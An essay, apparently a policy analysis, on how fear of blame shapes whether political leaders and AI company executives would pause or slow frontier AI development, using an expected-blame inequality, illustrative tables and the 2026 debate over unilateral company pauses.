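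But a company can use a powerful model for its own AI research without releasing it. A rule that covers only releases would leave the default unchanged for this use, which worries forecasters most. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei therefore asks for a power to block internal training and use as well. Lifland expects the judgments to be contested, but he supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks to the public.

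**An international agreement.** A treaty would protect each leader from being accused of stopping while a rival carried on, but it is also the hardest step to take. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. If talks fail, voters will struggle to decide whose fault it was because each government can accuse the others. That uncertainty does not protect a leader who signs a treaty and is then deceived.

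### Why blame might favor waiting

Like a lending boom, AI development continues unless someone stops it. People also benefit from it every day, while the danger is a prediction.

There is no agreed threshold at which AI becomes dangerous enough to stop developing it. Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum, from writing routine code to building a successor without any human understanding, and says the law needs a line somewhere in between. He has also written that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion, so outsiders could not easily show that it had ignored its standard.

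A rule that applies without a finding of danger could avoid the problem of the missing threshold. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. No official would have to announce that a catastrophe was near, and every company would face the same delay, so *F*, the blame for a needless precaution, should be small. Someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and wants a longer wait.

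Harm from AI may also be hard to trace to one decision. Suppose criminals cause a disaster with a model that anyone can download. Its developer trained it partly on the answers of a competitor's model, and a government agency had tested an earlier version. Investigators might find out exactly what happened and still disagree about whose decision mattered most.

Needless flood defenses waste money, but slowing AI may also let a rival company or country take the lead, and a leader can be blamed for that even if the danger is real. If a rival continues and the disaster takes years to arrive, the public will meanwhile see the rival's better products and growing income. Comparisons with other countries helped Jacinda Ardern in 2020 because their hospitals were full, but a leader who slowed AI could look worse by comparison for as long as nothing went wrong elsewhere.

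Executives can also lose their jobs for racing competitors. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive in December 2019. But both crashes involved one company's aircraft and a known design, so blame was much easier to assign than it might be for harm from AI.

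### Why blame might favor acting

Named people have warned publicly about AI, so leaders could hardly plead ignorance after a disaster. Leaders could still say that experts disagreed, and quote Decker and others to prove it.

A few people also make most of the decisions. Dozens of parties contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, but a handful of chief executives control the most advanced American models, and the president can do more than anyone else to restrain those executives. An inquiry would therefore begin with a short list of names. Being on that list would be more damaging if several of these leaders had publicly agreed with one another, because each could have asked the others to join a pause.

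If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the danger could also arrive while today's leaders are still in office. Trump's term and that of the House elected in November 2026 both last until January 2029. Officials would therefore lose much of the protection from blame that they have when a disaster is 50 years away. Trump cannot run for president again, however, so voters could punish only his party, and he would risk only his reputation. Chief executives have no fixed terms, and Altman's brief dismissal shows that their tenure can be uncertain.

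Polls suggest that the public would accept some delay. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The survey from early 2026 that Gioino cites also found majority support for more regulation. These answers should reassure a legislator considering safety rules more than a president considering a halt. Neither question asked whether people would accept losing jobs or letting China take the lead, and AI has changed a great deal since the Gallup survey.

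### The inequality with values for AI

The inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F* can show how much these features matter. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

Suppose that the danger has a 5% chance of being real (*p*), that blame for a miss would reach the leader 30% of the time (*s* = 0.3), and that this blame would be 20 times as bad as the blame for a needless public halt (*M* = 20 and *F* = 1). The expected blame for a miss is then

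0.05 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.3.

A leader who only minimizes blame will not order the halt, because it would bring 1 unit of blame to avoid 0.3. A private meeting might bring only 0.01 if it turns out to be needless. If the meeting leads to minor precautions that remove a tenth of the expected blame for a miss, the leader avoids 0.03, three times the blame for a needless meeting.

The minutes could reverse this result, because a record that the leader heard the warning may raise *s*. With these numbers, an increase from 0.30 to just over 0.32 would cancel the advantage of meeting. A leader who does not intend to act afterwards may therefore prefer not to ask, or to leave no minutes. Public warnings reduce this temptation, since a leader who has already read them gains little by avoiding a meeting.

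The value of *s* is the chance that the disaster comes soon enough for the leader to answer for it, multiplied by the chance that people then hold the leader responsible. Separating these two chances shows what earlier timelines and written warnings change. With starting values of 0.5 and 0.6, *s* is 0.3.

| Situation | *p* | *s* | Expected blame for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
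| Earlier timelines | 5% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Written warnings | 5% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Earlier timelines and written warnings | 5% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with the danger twice as likely | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.62 |

At a 5% risk, even certain blame (*s* = 1) would raise the total only to 1, which equals the blame for a needless halt. Better records and shorter timelines alone therefore can't make the halt the safer choice for the leader. The leader would also have to see the danger as more likely or expect a much heavier penalty for a miss. Short timelines could make a disaster more likely if they leave less time to develop safeguards.

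These figures leave out the race and assume that a halt removes all the danger. Let *e* be the share of the expected blame for a miss that a step removes, *q* the chance that a rival pulls ahead and people blame the leader for it, and *L* the size of that blame. The step is then safer than waiting when

*e* × *p* × *s* × *M* > *F* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose a national halt removes only half the danger because other countries continue, and carries a 30% chance of race blame of size 10. The halt then risks 1 + 3 = 4 in blame. An agreement might remove 90% of the danger, halve *F* because other leaders signed too, and cut the chance of race blame to 5%. The table compares all four steps. For simplicity, it uses the same *s* and *M* for a chief executive as for a head of government.

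| Step | *e* | Blame risked by acting (*F* + *q* × *L*) | Blame avoided, starting values | Blame avoided, last row of the table above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | 0.1 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Short company pause | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| National halt | 0.5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| International agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

With the starting values, only the meeting is worthwhile for the leader. With the higher values, the company pause and the agreement are also worthwhile, but the national halt is not. The agreement slows more of the world than the national halt does, but it is less dangerous to the leader who signs it. Even without race blame, the national halt would not be worthwhile, because the leader would still lose 1 to avoid losing 0.81.

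The result for the agreement is sensitive to the chance of race blame. If that chance were 10% instead of 5%, the agreement would risk 1.5 to avoid 1.46. Whether a self-interested leader would sign could therefore depend on having reliable ways to check that other countries had stopped. The leader would also need another government's consent, though proposing talks is about as easy as holding a meeting.

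### Whether one company should stop first

In the fall of 2026, people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous argued about whether a worried company should stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander opened the debate with a post called "Against SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Alexander uses the name for the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit.

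Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he thinks it will probably not happen. His fallback is for the companies that care most about alignment to stay ahead of the rest, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use their lead to work on safety. If they stop now, they will not have that lead later. Decker adds that safety measures take money and time that only a company with a comfortable lead can spare, and that trailing companies would take more risks once they caught up.

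In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) answers that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company stops its research on new capabilities, invites others to follow, and moves its staff to alignment and products. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

If a company paused training but resumed when rivals refused to join, it would limit the blame it could face for losing the race, because it could lose only the months it spent paused. The pause would also show publicly that rivals had refused. But the chief executive who restarted training would have to explain why the danger no longer justified stopping, when the only change was that competitors had carried on.

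Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would more easily promise to stop if others did. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving's own proposal has the same difficulty, since a company that has paused must judge whether its rivals have really followed. A competitor might, for example, stop its largest training runs but continue smaller experiments. The decision would be easier to defend if the company named in advance a date for resuming and the evidence that would postpone it.

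Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for the failure of a global pause. He doubts that moderate calls to stop would damage those preparations, and thinks employees raise the alarm when they resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have had some effect, since many members of Congress then contacted Alex Bores.

The critics' moral objection bears more directly on blame. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as openly trying to win the race. In both cases, a group that believes it is the good side builds something dangerous before the bad side can. He asks whether the world would be better if everyone reasoned this way.

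Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply, which compares stopping alone to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace instead imagines that drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them.

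After a catastrophe, survivors would have to choose between these comparisons. If they accepted Alexander's, a chief executive whose model caused the disaster could say that a worse company would have built it anyway, and *M* would shrink. If they accepted Pace's, that defense would sound like an admission that the chief executive had known what the technology might do. Nobody knows which comparison would prevail, so a chief executive who relies on this defense takes a considerable personal risk.

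### Whether too little regulation is the worse mistake

Too much regulation would delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Amodei also warns that laws written before the risks are clear can create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Society can correct most of these mistakes later, though too late for patients who die in the meantime. Too little regulation could lead to a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. If the two errors were equally likely, this difference would favor erring toward too much regulation.

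The argument is weaker if excessive regulation could also do permanent damage. Amodei, who supports slowing AI, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a rival would continue and what it would gain. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay on slowing AI that the race to build it need not resemble an arms race. If the technology is likely to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, building it first has little value, and a rival who understands this also has a reason to stop.

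Lifland reaches a different conclusion from Amodei because he thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. His plan resembles Irving's conditional pause, but applies to a country instead of a company.

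A leader can lose their career only once, so a president could fear blame for falling behind China as much as blame for a catastrophe.

### Self-interest and the fear of helping China

Some critics see calls for a slowdown as a business strategy. The EconoTimes article argues that a pause could help leading AI companies delay stricter laws, recover their enormous spending and focus on profits. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. A pause might also give the leading companies a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

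People who consider AI dangerous may still refuse to give credit to a chief executive whose company would gain from slower competition, much as voters distrust the mayor's flood wall in Gailmard and Patty's model. This suspicion can make a sincere warning less effective and more damaging to the person who gives it, though the suspicion does not show that the danger is imaginary.

Letting outsiders decide when companies must slow down would reduce the suspicion, just as having an independent body award the contract would reduce suspicion of the mayor. Amodei's three-stage plan starts with independent safety reviewers inside AI companies, then moves to common standards among democracies, and then to global agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to the first stage. Reviewers who could only report a danger would reduce suspicion less than reviewers who could order a halt, because the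 chief executive would still choose when to stop.

Other critics say that a slowdown would let China win, which was Trump's reason for rejecting one. This objection applies to a unilateral pause, not a mutual one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause while the supporter keeps explaining that both countries would stop training new models, though people could still use existing ones. The supporter accepts that China might refuse or secretly cheat, and considers these the objections worth debating. Governments could partly check compliance, because advanced AI needs scarce chips and very large data centers.

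The objection is stronger against a halt by the United States alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security. But he also estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which allows a short delay but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

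Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. They also expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace the best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe, and perhaps the model itself. If that happened, the leader who refused to slow down would be the one accused of helping China.
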